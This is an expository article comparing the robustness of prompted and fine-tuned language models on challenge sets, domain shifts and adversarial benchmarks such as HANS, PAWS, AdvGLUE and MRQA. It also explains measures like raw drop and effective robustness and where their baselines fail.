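# How Prompted and Fine-Tuned Language Models Hold Up on Unfamiliar and Adversarial Data

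## Prompted models, fine-tuned models and shifted test data

A language model first learns to predict words from a very large body of text, in a stage called pretraining. There are two main ways to then direct it to a particular task. A user can describe the task, or show examples of it, in the prompt, the text the model receives as input. Alternatively, a developer can train the model further on labelled examples, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Either method can work well on test questions that resemble the examples. Accuracy often falls when the questions come from a different source, and it may fall by different amounts for the two methods.

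Natural language inference is a convenient task for comparing prompted and fine-tuned models. The model gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to decide whether the first entails the second. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) gives the example of the premise "The actor was paid by the judge" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". Every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, but the premise says that the judge paid the actor, so it does not entail the hypothesis.

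### One item in four set-ups

In zero-shot prompting, the model receives the two sentences and an instruction such as "Does the first sentence imply the second? Answer yes or no", but no solved examples, and its weights stay the same. It computes a probability for each possible next word, and the user checks whether "yes" or "no" is more probable.

In-context learning puts solved examples, called demonstrations, before the same question. Each demonstration is a premise and a hypothesis with the right label. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) typically used 10 to 100 demonstrations with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, because the model's input could hold only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). The weights again stay unchanged, and the demonstrations affect only the intermediate values that the network computes for that prompt. Brown and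 colleagues also counted a bare instruction as in-context learning, but the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term only for prompts with demonstrations, which distinguishes the two set-ups.

Fine-tuning stores the task in the weights instead. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, joined the premise and hypothesis into one sequence, placed a special marker in front and took the vector $C$ that the network's last layer computes for that marker. A new classifier layer $W$, with one row of weights per label, turns this vector into label probabilities, $\text{softmax}(CW^{T})$. With three labels (entailment, neutral and contradiction) and the 768-number vectors of the smaller BERT model, this layer adds only 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights, but training also adjusts the roughly 110 million pretrained weights. MNLI, a collection of inference pairs from several genres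 of text, has 392,702 training examples. Devlin and colleagues passed through them three times in batches of 32, which comes to nearly 37,000 weight updates. After this training, the model receives the actor-and-judge pair with no instruction and no demonstration.

Prompt-based fine-tuning still trains the model but doesn't add a new layer. Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, rewrote each pair of sentences as text with a gap: "The actor was paid by the judge? (blank), the actor paid the judge." "Yes" stands for entailment, "Maybe" for neutral and "No" for contradiction, so the probability of entailment is the probability of "Yes" in the gap. The model already filled gaps like this in pretraining, so it needs no new weights, though training still changes the existing ones.

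Accuracy depends a good deal on what the label words meant in pretraining. Gao and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, on 16 examples per label from another inference dataset, SNLI. Accuracy was 77.2% with the natural label words and 60.6% when they shuffled the same three words among the labels. Standard fine-tuning with a new layer reached 48.4%.

### What "in-distribution" means without training data

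McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, call a test in-distribution when its examples are new but come from the same distribution as the training set, and out-of-distribution when they come from a different one. Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, write the in-distribution condition as

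$$P_{\text{train}}(X,Y) = P_{\text{test}}(X,Y),$$

where $X$ is the input and $Y$ the label. The equality can fail because the texts change, or because the relation between text and label changes. For a model fine-tuned on MNLI the definition is easy to apply: unused MNLI pairs are in-distribution, and pairs that somebody built in another way are not.

The term "in-distribution" is harder to apply to a prompted model. If the demonstrations come from MNLI, experimenters can reasonably call further MNLI pairs in-distribution. But ten pairs are compatible with many distributions, so they don't identify the one the experimenter had in mind. A zero-shot prompt contains no task examples, so the term has no literal meaning. The only training distribution is then the pretraining text, where inference pairs in MNLI's format may be rare or common.

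A fine-tuned model may score lower on a second test than on MNLI partly because the second test differs from the data it was trained on. If a zero-shot model's score drops in the same way, the second test may simply be harder for it.

### Kinds of shifted test

A challenge set is a test built so that a model relying on a known shortcut gives wrong answers. A shortcut is a surface feature that predicts the label in the training examples but not in general. In paraphrase detection, shared vocabulary is one shortcut. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" have the same words but different meanings. Quora Question Pairs, a standard training set for the task, contains few pairs like that.

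Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built *PAWS*, a set of 108,463 sentence pairs with high word overlap. Their program swapped words or names of the same type within a sentence and kept the results that a language model scored as natural. Swaps mostly change the meaning, so for balance the program also translated sentences into German and back, which mostly preserves it. Five human raters then judged whether each pair was a paraphrase. BERT fine-tuned on the Quora pairs scored above 90% on Quora data but 33% on PAWS pairs made from the same source. Only 31.3% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so a program that answered "paraphrase" every time would have done about as well. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised BERT's accuracy to 85%.

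Under domain shift, the test text comes from a different source than the training text but isn't designed to mislead the model. In *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*, Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019) had teams train question-answering systems on six datasets and tested the systems on twelve others. Systems trained on passages from Wikipedia, news sites and web searches had to answer questions about texts such as biomedical abstracts and film plots. The datasets also differ in who wrote the questions and whether the writer had read the passage, so it is difficult to say what caused any particular drop in performance.

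Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) removed most of that ambiguity in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. They built new test sets, called SquadShifts, by repeating the procedure behind SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and changing only the source of the passages. Across more than 100 models, the average F1 score, which gives partial credit for an answer that shares words with the reference answer, fell by 3.8 points on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. Members of the research team answered questions from the same sets and lost 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points, so the new questions were not much harder for people. Models with higher SQuAD scores also scored higher on the new sets, and the measure called effective robustness is based on this nearly linear relationship.

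Adversarial rewording changes a test item so that a model's answer changes while the correct label stays the same. An attacker might write "fo01ish" for "foolish", or paste a random web link after a question. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) applied 14 attack methods to tasks from GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tests. They filtered out around 90% of the algorithm-generated rewordings because these either changed the meaning or misled human annotators too. The average score of ELECTRA, a fine-tuned model, dropped from 93.16 to 41.69 on the remaining items, which make up AdvGLUE.

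To build AdvGLUE, Wang and colleagues searched for rewordings that fooled BERT and RoBERTa models trained on GLUE, and kept the ones that worked across those models. They did not tune the attacks against prompted models, so if a prompted model's performance drops less than a fine-tuned model's, the difference could partly reflect how the team selected the items. An attacker can also tamper with the demonstrations given to a prompted model, which AdvGLUE does not test.

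Contrast sets instead use small edits that change the correct label. One item from Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, pairs the question of whether school uniforms should be worn with the opinion that uniforms emphasise social divisions. The label is "against", but changing "worn" to "banned" in the question makes it "for". Experts made such edits for ten datasets without a model in the loop, and model performance fell by up to 25%. Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets, like challenge sets, can only expose failures, since a model that passes may still go wrong on nearby items that nobody wrote.

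### How HANS works

HANS, the challenge set that McCoy and colleagues built for natural language inference, starts from three rules of thumb that a model might pick up in training:

- **Lexical overlap:** the premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. The rule fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
- **Subsequence:** the premise entails any unbroken run of its words. It fails on "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
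- **Constituent:** the premise entails any complete phrase or clause in its grammatical structure. It fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

Each rule is a special case of the one before it. For every rule, the team wrote ten sentence templates, five in which the rule gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one. A program filled each of the thirty templates with simple nouns and verbs to produce 1,000 examples. Half of the 30,000 examples are labeled "entailment" and half "non-entailment". The team chose vocabulary that made every sentence plausible, so that a model couldn't identify the false hypotheses by their oddness.

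Now suppose a model answers "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. In HANS they always do. The model gets all 15,000 supporting items right and all 15,000 opposing items wrong:

$$\frac{100\% + 0\%}{2} = 50\%.$$

Random guessing also gives a total of 50%, with about 50% on each half. A model that always answers "non-entailment" gets the same total, so the total cannot distinguish them. Higher totals can be ambiguous too. A score of 70% could mean 70% on both halves, or 100% on one and 40% on the other, and the second model still relies heavily on the shortcut. Separate scores for the two halves are needed to tell these models apart.

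BERT shows the problem in practice. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned it on MNLI, where it scored 84%, and then tested it on HANS, counting both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "non-entailment":

| Rule | Rule gives the right answer | Rule gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

The errors are systematic, even though the average over all six cells is about 55%, close to what guessing would give. On sentences with subject and object exchanged ("The judge called the lawyer", "The lawyer called the judge"), BERT got none right. Crowdworkers also found HANS fairly hard, but they did about equally well on entailment items (75% correct) and the rest (77%).

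The training data partly explain this. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MNLI training pairs that support the lexical overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right 89% of the time it applies. When they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training set, BERT scored 100% in all six cells. BERT could evidently learn the distinction, although the extra examples also made HANS in-distribution.

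A single fine-tuned model is weak evidence, however. In *BERTs of a feather*, McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the starting weights of the classifier layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their scores ranged from 0% to 66% on the examples with exchanged subjects and objects.

A model fine-tuned on MNLI is trained on all 2,419 of those full-overlap pairs, usually several times. They make up only 0.6% of the training set, so a prompt with ten randomly chosen MNLI pairs would contain none of them about 94% of the time. This is one reason to expect less damage from prompting, at least for this shortcut. Brown and colleagues argued more generally that models have more room to exploit accidental patterns when they are more expressive and their training data is narrower. They argued that a few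 demonstrations carry less of that risk than a large, narrow dataset, but they did not fine-tune GPT-3 to test this.

Du and colleagues describe an early comparison with a similar result. Prompted GPT-3 scored slightly below fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and the Quora pairs, but above them in most settings on HANS and PAWS, though there was still a large gap between its scores on the two halves of HANS. However, GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and the larger BERT model has 340 million, so the models differed in size as well as method. This comparison alone therefore doesn't settle whether prompted models lose less accuracy than fine-tuned ones when the test data shift, or why.

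## Three measures of robustness and how they disagree

Two researchers can agree on every test score and still disagree about which model is more robust, because there are at least three measures in use:

- **Out-of-distribution accuracy** is the share of correct answers on the shifted test.
- **The raw drop** is in-distribution accuracy minus out-of-distribution accuracy.
- **Effective robustness** is out-of-distribution accuracy minus the accuracy one would expect from a model with the same in-distribution accuracy. The expectation comes from a group of other models.

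Someone choosing a model for a known kind of shifted data mostly needs out-of-distribution accuracy. The raw drop is more useful to someone who has tested a model on familiar data and wonders how far to trust that score elsewhere. Effective robustness is mainly a research tool for distinguishing methods that help specifically with shifted data from methods that raise accuracy everywhere.

### Accuracy and the raw drop

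Si, Gan and colleagues (2022), in *Prompting GPT-3 to Be Reliable*, compared prompting with fine-tuning on HANS, PAWS, AdvGLUE, contrast sets and MRQA. Their main prompted model was Code-Davinci-002, a later version of GPT-3. For most tests they gave it 16 demonstrations drawn at random from ordinary training data, such as MNLI for HANS and the Quora pairs for PAWS. For MRQA they used the same eight demonstrations, drawn from the source datasets, for every target dataset. The comparison models were mainly BERT and RoBERTa, which are much smaller than GPT-3 and were fully fine-tuned on the ordinary training data.

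| Shifted test | RoBERTa, in → out | Drop | GPT-3, in → out | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 89.1 → 77.1 | 12.0 | 77.6 → 75.3 | 2.3 |
| PAWS | 89.0 → 39.5 | 49.5 | 83.5 → 73.7 | 9.8 |
| AdvGLUE | 91.7 → 51.7 | 40.0 | 84.2 → 69.3 | 14.9 |
| Contrast set (yes/no questions) | 86.1 → 71.1 | 15.0 | 85.5 → 80.0 | 5.5 |
| MRQA (F1) | 81.6 → 62.1 | 19.5 | 79.8 → 77.2 | 2.6 |

On PAWS the prompted model does much better by either measure. On HANS the two measures disagree. GPT-3 loses only 2.3 points and RoBERTa loses 12.0, but RoBERTa still gets more items right, 77.1% against 75.3%. Si and colleagues write that GPT-3 has higher accuracy on the out-of-distribution tests, but on HANS that is true only against BERT (71.4%), not RoBERTa. McCoy and colleagues saw some HANS scores vary enormously between training runs of the same model, so a lead of 1.8 points is weak evidence that RoBERTa is better.

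GPT-3's small drop on HANS is due in large part to its low starting point, since it scored 11.5 points below RoBERTa on MNLI. MNLI also has three labels while HANS has two, so random guessing would score about 33% on MNLI and 50% on HANS, a gain of 17 points. If some of GPT-3's errors on MNLI were confusions between "neutral" and "contradiction", the same confusions would not count as errors on HANS, which combines those two labels. The drop would then understate how difficult the HANS sentences were for GPT-3.

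The HANS average also obscures large differences between item types. Where the shortcuts give the right answer, GPT-3 scored between 84.0% and 87.9%, averaging about 86%. Where they give the wrong answer, it averaged about 64%, with 96.9% on lexical overlap, 53.7% on subsequence and 42.2% on constituent items. A model with a drop of 2.3 points can evidently still rely on two of the three shortcuts.

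Accuracy and drop also rank models differently within AdvGLUE. In one of its tasks, QNLI, models decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Under attack, the accuracy of ALBERT, another fine-tuned relative of BERT, fell from 95.3% to 63.8%, and GPT-3's fell from 79.8% to 57.4%. ALBERT had the larger drop, 31.5 points compared with 22.4, but was still more accurate on the attacked items.

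A small drop can be a sign that a model cannot do the task. Si and colleagues also tested Text-Curie-001, a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion weights, on the paraphrase tests. It scored 40.1% on the Quora pairs and 32.1% on PAWS. Its drop of 8.0 points is smaller than the 9.8 of the far better Code-Davinci-002, but both of its scores are worse than random guessing. The number of demonstrations also affects the drop. With four instead of 16, Code-Davinci-002 scored lower on the Quora pairs (78.2%) and higher on PAWS (80.5%), so its drop became negative.

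*Measuring the Robustness of Natural Language Processing Models to Domain Shifts* distinguishes two ways to measure a performance drop under domain shift. The usual source drop is the model's score on the source domain minus its out-of-distribution score. The target drop instead starts from the score the model reaches on the target domain when its examples also come from that domain. On MRQA, GPT-3's source drop was 2.6 points. Its target drop was zero, because demonstrations from the target datasets gave the same average F1 (77.2) as demonstrations from the source datasets. The source drop may therefore mean only that the target questions were harder.

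### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed effective robustness to account for differences in starting accuracy. Effective robustness measures whether a model does better on shifted data than its ordinary accuracy would predict. In their example, one classifier falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the shifted test, but it loses 14 points while the first loses 5.

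They could form such an expectation because ordinary accuracy turned out to be an excellent predictor. They took 78 classifiers trained in standard ways on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Accuracy on the original ImageNet test almost perfectly predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2, a later reproduction of that test. The line through these models is the baseline, and effective robustness is a model's vertical distance from it:

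$$\rho = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}} - \text{expit}\big(w \cdot \text{logit}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + b\big)$$

Here $\text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$ is the log-odds of a correct answer, and expit is its inverse, which turns log-odds back into an accuracy. The values of $w$ and $b$ come from a linear regression on the baseline models.

Log-odds make sense because a point of accuracy means more near the top of the scale. Going from 98% to 99% halves the errors, while going from 50% to 51% hardly changes them. Log-odds also keep the predicted accuracy between 0% and 100%, and they fit better. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021), the line for ImageNet explains 98.4% of the variance with plain accuracies and 99.6% with log-odds. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the advantage is clearest when the models' accuracies span a wide range.

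Suppose, using invented numbers, that the regression gives $w = 1$ and $b = -0.8$. Subtracting 0.8 from the log-odds multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{-0.8}$, or about 0.45. Model A is right 90% of the time in distribution, which is odds of 9 to 1. The baseline lowers these to about 4.04 to 1, or 80.2%. Model B is right 75% of the time in distribution, and its odds fall from 3 to 1 to about 1.35 to 1, or 57.4%.

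| Invented example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy | 90% | 75% |
| Out-of-distribution accuracy | 80% | 65% |
| Raw drop | 10 points | 10 points |
| Expected out-of-distribution accuracy | 80.2% | 57.4% |
| Effective robustness | −0.2 | +7.6 |

Model A is more accurate and both models lose 10 points, but Model B has higher effective robustness because models at its accuracy level usually lose about 18 points under this baseline.

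The result depends on which models are used to fit the baseline line. Taori and colleagues used only classifiers without extra training data or special robustness methods. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) used fully fine-tuned models. These models then average about zero by construction, and a positive value for a prompted model means that it scores higher out of distribution than the line predicts for a fine-tuned model with the same in-distribution accuracy.

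A model can also have high effective robustness and still be less accurate than an ordinary model on both the original and the shifted test. On a test made from neighbouring video frames, Taori and colleagues found that classifiers trained to resist small pixel changes had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points. But the ResNet50 networks among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than a ResNet50 with ordinary training. Taori and colleagues use the term relative robustness for this change in out-of-distribution accuracy when a method is added to a given model. They argue that a useful method should improve both effective and relative robustness.

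### Where the baseline fits badly

Applying the formula to the HANS results above gives a very unreliable estimate of GPT-3's effective robustness. A line through BERT and RoBERTa, on the log-odds scale, has $w \approx 1.11$ and $b \approx -1.12$. It predicts 56.5% on HANS for a model with GPT-3's MNLI score, so GPT-3's effective robustness would be about +19 points, even though RoBERTa is slightly more accurate on HANS. But any two points lie on a line, and GPT-3's MNLI score is well below both of them, so the prediction is an extrapolation.

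More models would not necessarily help. The BERT models that McCoy and colleagues trained had nearly equal MNLI scores but differed widely on some HANS items. A line that predicts HANS accuracy from MNLI accuracy cannot account for such differences.

Shortcuts may also make the relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy nonlinear. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 image classifiers on each of several datasets. In some of these, a shortcut held for most of the training images, such as cats being mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. The test sets contained equal numbers of images that followed and broke the pattern. The two accuracies followed a curve, and a stronger shortcut in the training data made it more curved. Training on MNLI and testing on HANS is similar, since the overlap rule is usually right in MNLI but right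 only half the time in HANS. Results from images may not carry over to text, but they are a reason to check for a curve before fitting a straight baseline to a challenge set.

For text, *GLUE-X* (2022) reports a clear linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on some GLUE tasks, including QNLI, but an extremely weak one on Quora Question Pairs, the training set used in the PAWS comparison. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) collects cases where higher in-distribution accuracy goes with lower out-of-distribution accuracy, and links them to severe shifts.

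Even with a good baseline, a result covers only one shifted test. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 models of up to 32 billion parameters on at most 128 examples from MNLI or SNLI. They tested each model repeatedly during training on seven other inference datasets, including HANS and PAWS, and subtracted from each score the value predicted from in-distribution accuracy. They found no general tendency for models that beat the prediction on one dataset to beat it on the others at the same point in training. If robustness were one general property, that tendency should appear. For the same two datasets, these differences could rise and fall together in one model and move in opposite directions in another, so better-than-expected accuracy on HANS is weak evidence of the same on PAWS.

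### Which test counts as in-distribution?

Effective robustness assumes that the in-distribution test is in fact in-distribution for every model compared. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that when this assumption is false, the conclusion about which models are more robust can reverse. The paper compared classifiers trained on ImageNet with CLIP models, which had learned from the captioned images in a collection called YFCC and could sort images into classes zero-shot.

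When ImageNet was the in-distribution test, the CLIP models were generally more accurate on ImageNetV2 than ImageNet classifiers with the same in-distribution score. When a test set from YFCC was used instead, the ImageNet classifiers were mostly more accurate on ImageNetV2 at the same in-distribution score, even though the models and their ImageNetV2 scores had not changed. A model tends to score lower on a test that does not match its training data. The lower score reduces the model's predicted accuracy on the shifted test, which makes the prediction easier to exceed.

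Shi and colleagues' solution is to use one in-distribution test for each training distribution. With accuracies $x$ and $y$ on two such tests, the expected out-of-distribution accuracy becomes

$$\beta(x, y) = \text{expit}\big(w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b\big),$$

which is a plane instead of a line on the log-odds scale. Effective robustness is still the actual accuracy minus the expected one. To get enough variety for the fit, they trained over a hundred models on parts of each dataset and on mixtures of the two. The captioned collections have no class labels, so a program assigned them by looking for ImageNet class names in the tags or captions.

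Most of the apparent gains disappeared:

| Models | Shifted tests | Effective robustness, one in-distribution test | Two in-distribution tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifiers | three resembling CIFAR-10 | +2.6 | 0.0 |
| CLIP, trained on YFCC | four resembling ImageNet | +2.6 | +0.8 |
| CLIP, trained on 15 million LAION images | four resembling ImageNet | +6.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenCLIP, trained on 400 million LAION images | four resembling ImageNet | +22.6 | +1.3 |

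CIFAR-10 is a smaller image dataset, and LAION is another captioned collection. The effect is not limited to CLIP, since the ImageNet classifiers in the first row, which had not been trained on CIFAR-10, seemed robust when it was the only in-distribution test.

Using a plane instead of a line cut the average prediction error for the OpenCLIP models from 22.6 to 2.6 points. A plane always fits the data it is fitted to at least as well as a line, since it has an extra number to adjust, but Shi and colleagues did not use the OpenCLIP models to fit the plane. A more serious concern is that some errors cancel out in the averages. On ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, OpenCLIP's effective robustness fell from 39.8 points to 7.5, which is still sizeable.

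Accuracy on the two in-distribution tests already predicts most of OpenCLIP's accuracy on the shifted tests, which leaves much less to credit to zero-shot use itself. The correction does not change any model's accuracy, so somebody who needs a model to recognise sculptures can ignore it.

Prompted language models are in a similar position to CLIP. MNLI is much more in-distribution for a fine-tuned RoBERTa than for GPT-3 with 16 demonstrations. Using MNLI as the only in-distribution test probably lowers the HANS accuracy that a baseline predicts for GPT-3, and so inflates GPT-3's effective robustness. The raw drop has the same weakness because it is also measured from the MNLI score. Awadalla and colleagues likewise used SQuAD as the in-distribution test for every model, including zero-shot models that were given no SQuAD examples for the task.

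Shi and colleagues left language data to future work, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published an application of their correction to language models. There are practical reasons for this. The method requires knowing what every model trained on, which developers often keep private. It also needs a labelled test that represents the pretraining data. Shi and colleagues got their labels from captions, which often name the object in the picture, but ordinary web text rarely comes with a labelled premise and hypothesis. Fitting the plane also takes many models trained on known mixtures of data, which is expensive for large language models.

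Some language models have been trained more than others on the kind of task a benchmark tests, even without seeing the test items, and this distorts comparisons between them. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task data before comparing them. This works for ranking pretrained models, but it cannot settle whether prompting is more robust than fine-tuning, because every model has then been fine-tuned.

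Another way to avoid the problem is to invent the task. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses artificial languages defined by formal rules, partly because some models may already have trained on public datasets. With these languages, the experimenters know exactly which strings belong to the training language and how far each test language departs from it. Fine-tuning did better than in-context learning on the training language, and the two did about equally well on the altered languages. The two methods are about equally robust when measured by out-of-distribution performance, but in-context learning is more robust when measured by the raw drop, only because it did worse on the training language.

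## Effective robustness in question answering and language inference

The main evidence that prompted models have higher effective robustness than fine-tuned ones comes from question answering. Awadalla and colleagues compared more than 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion weights, all from 2022 or earlier. They used SQuAD as the in-distribution dataset, and the four SquadShifts sets and eleven other datasets as out-of-distribution tests, with questions on subjects including CNN articles, film plots, medical papers and school science.

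They plotted each model's F1 score on SQuAD against its average F1 on the fifteen other datasets. The baseline is the trend among models they fully fine-tuned on SQuAD, after adding a new layer that marks where the answer starts and ends in the passage.

### Results by method

| Method | Examples from SQuAD | Position on the plot |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with a new layer | all | on the baseline, by construction |
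| Fine-tuning with a new layer | 16 to 1,024 | close to the baseline |
| Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small share of the weights | all | no noticeable gain over training all weights |
| RXF and FreeLB, training methods meant to increase robustness | all | close to the baseline |
| Prompt-based fine-tuning | 16 to 1,024 | above the baseline |
| In-context learning | 1 or 4 | well above the baseline |
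| Zero-shot prompting | none | well above the baseline |

Models with a new layer stayed close to the baseline even with few training examples, so a small number of examples is not enough to make a model robust. The new layer starts from random weights and has to learn the task entirely from SQuAD. Awadalla and colleagues think that prompt-based fine-tuning keeps some of the robustness of zero-shot prompting because it starts from what the model can already do when prompted.

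The model with the highest SQuAD score was fully fine-tuned. It did about as well on the shifted datasets as the best in-context model and scored over 10 points higher on SQuAD. The in-context model has higher effective robustness because its score dropped less from a lower starting point, but accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer it.

Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned GPT models on small samples of SQuAD. Increasing the sample from 16 to 1,024 examples raised the models' SQuAD scores but lowered their effective robustness. Each comparison starts from the same pretrained model, so differences in size or pretraining can't explain the decline. The team suggests that the training overspecialises the model. Even with lower effective robustness, F1 on the other datasets may have risen, but by less than the baseline predicts.

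The average over fifteen datasets hides some exceptions:

- **New Wikipedia questions (SquadShifts).** All kinds of models scored nearly as well as on SQuAD, so there was hardly any loss for prompting to prevent.
- **DROP.** Answers here often require counting or arithmetic. Fine-tuned models improved slowly until they reached an F1 of about 70 on SQuAD and quickly after that, so a single straight line fits them badly.
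- **SearchQA.** This dataset combines Jeopardy! questions with text from Google results. Most zero-shot and in-context models had no advantage on it. The exceptions were two of the larger models, GPT-J with 6 billion weights and OPT with 175 billion.

### Model size, shortened passages and short training

Awadalla and colleagues did not match model sizes across methods, so the prompted models could be more robust because they are larger. Among fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 models, effective robustness was not strongly related to the number of weights, but the largest GPT-2 has only about 1.5 billion.

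*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extends this result to models with 7 billion weights. It covers eleven models pretrained on different collections of text, from a small OPT model to Llama 2 and two models derived from it. After fine-tuning on SQuAD, all of them lay on the same line when tested on SquadShifts, and the same was true for models fine-tuned on MNLI and tested on SNLI. A general benefit of size therefore does not easily explain why the prompted models lie above the baseline. But size could matter more for prompting than for fine-tuning, and the SearchQA results suggest that it sometimes does. GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo, the two largest models that Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned on few examples, were also more robust than the smaller ones.

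The in-context models were at a disadvantage. They saw only one or four randomly chosen SQuAD examples, and the team cut the passage in each example to 100 tokens and the test passages to 200, which must have removed some of the answers. SQuAD passages are single paragraphs, while news articles and collected search results can be much longer, so cutting the test passages probably lowered F1 more on the other datasets than on SQuAD. If so, the in-context models are more robust than they appear in the plot.

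The small number of demonstrations could have the opposite effect, because a model can learn much less about SQuAD's typical answers from one or four examples than from its roughly 88,000 training questions. SQuAD is therefore less in-distribution for the in-context models, which may inflate their effective robustness, as with GPT-3 on MNLI.

Awadalla and colleagues' fine-tuning runs may also have been too short. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* describes them as "suboptimal" because they lasted only two to five epochs, or passes through the training data. That paper's own runs lasted 50 epochs, but on at most 1,024 strings. That is about 51,000 training examples, counting repeats, compared with about 175,000 in two epochs of SQuAD.

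Longer training also seems unlikely to change the conclusion, since it would have to lift a model off the baseline. The parameter-efficient runs lasted up to 10 or 15 epochs and were no more robust. Models trained on a small part of SQuAD lay close to the same trend, which suggests that changing the amount of training mostly moves a model along the line. Chance differences between runs were small too. Six RoBERTa-large models that differed only in data order and starting weights had nearly the same average effective robustness, unlike the BERT models, whose scores on some HANS items varied widely.

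### Inference and sentiment

Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, found less favourable results for prompting. They tested whether models that need fewer training examples to reach a given in-distribution accuracy are also more accurate out of distribution at that level. They trained models on subsets of different sizes, tuned the training settings separately for each subset, and interpolated between the results. This let them compare two methods at equal in-distribution accuracy without a single shared baseline.

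For inference, they trained on either MNLI or SNLI and tested on the other, as well as on HANS and MedNLI, which contains clinical text. For sentiment, where a model labels a review as positive or negative, they used film reviews from IMDb, single sentences from SST-2 and Amazon reviews. They applied standard fine-tuning, prompt-based fine-tuning and zero-shot prompting to the same BERT-base model. They also tested text-davinci-001, a much larger GPT-3 model, with zero-shot prompting.

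Prompt-based fine-tuning was more robust on average than standard fine-tuning, but only with little training data. The advantage had essentially disappeared at about 1,000 examples for inference and about 130 for sentiment. This fits the decline that Awadalla and colleagues saw between 16 and 1,024 examples. Surprisingly, zero-shot prompting lay on or below the trend for prompt-based fine-tuning, even though it uses no in-distribution examples that could teach a model shortcuts.

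Liu and colleagues also varied the size of fine-tuned BERT models and the amount of text that RoBERTa models had seen in pretraining, from 10 million to 1 billion tokens. Both changes reduced the number of training examples a model needed in all three tasks. Their effect on average robustness depended on the task:

| Change | Inference | Sentiment | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based instead of standard fine-tuning | higher with few examples | higher with few examples | not tested |
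| Larger model | about the same | higher | about the same |
| More pretraining text | higher | higher | about the same |

For question answering, this agrees with Awadalla and colleagues' finding that size matters little among fine-tuned models, but the sentiment results show that the same cannot be assumed for other tasks. In sentiment analysis, a gap between a small fine-tuned model and a large prompted one could have nothing to do with prompting.

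Results on individual test sets often contradicted the averages. When BERT was trained on MNLI and tested on SNLI, prompt-based fine-tuning needed fewer examples but was no more robust. In sentiment analysis, larger models were more robust on average, but less robust than smaller ones when trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb reviews. SST-2 consists of single sentences and IMDb of whole paragraphs, and larger models were no better at handling the extra length. Their accuracy rose on SST-2 but not on IMDb, so their effective robustness fell.

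### Why the two studies can differ

Part of the disagreement over zero-shot prompting comes from the choice of baseline. Awadalla and colleagues compared it with standard fine-tuning, while Liu and colleagues compared it with prompt-based fine-tuning, which is more robust than standard fine-tuning when examples are few. A zero-shot model that lies on the trend for prompt-based fine-tuning could therefore still lie above the trend for standard fine-tuning. This can't be the whole explanation, because in question answering zero-shot models also lay above models with few-shot prompt-based fine-tuning.

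The task probably matters as well. The question-answering datasets generally require a model to find a short answer in a passage, and ordinary web text contains many questions followed by answers. Inference labels depend more on convention. Whether a hypothesis is "neutral" or a "contradiction" depends partly on the annotators' instructions, which a zero-shot prompt mostly leaves out. A prompted model that misinterprets the labels will do so on MNLI, SNLI and MedNLI alike, so avoiding MNLI's shortcuts may not help it much.

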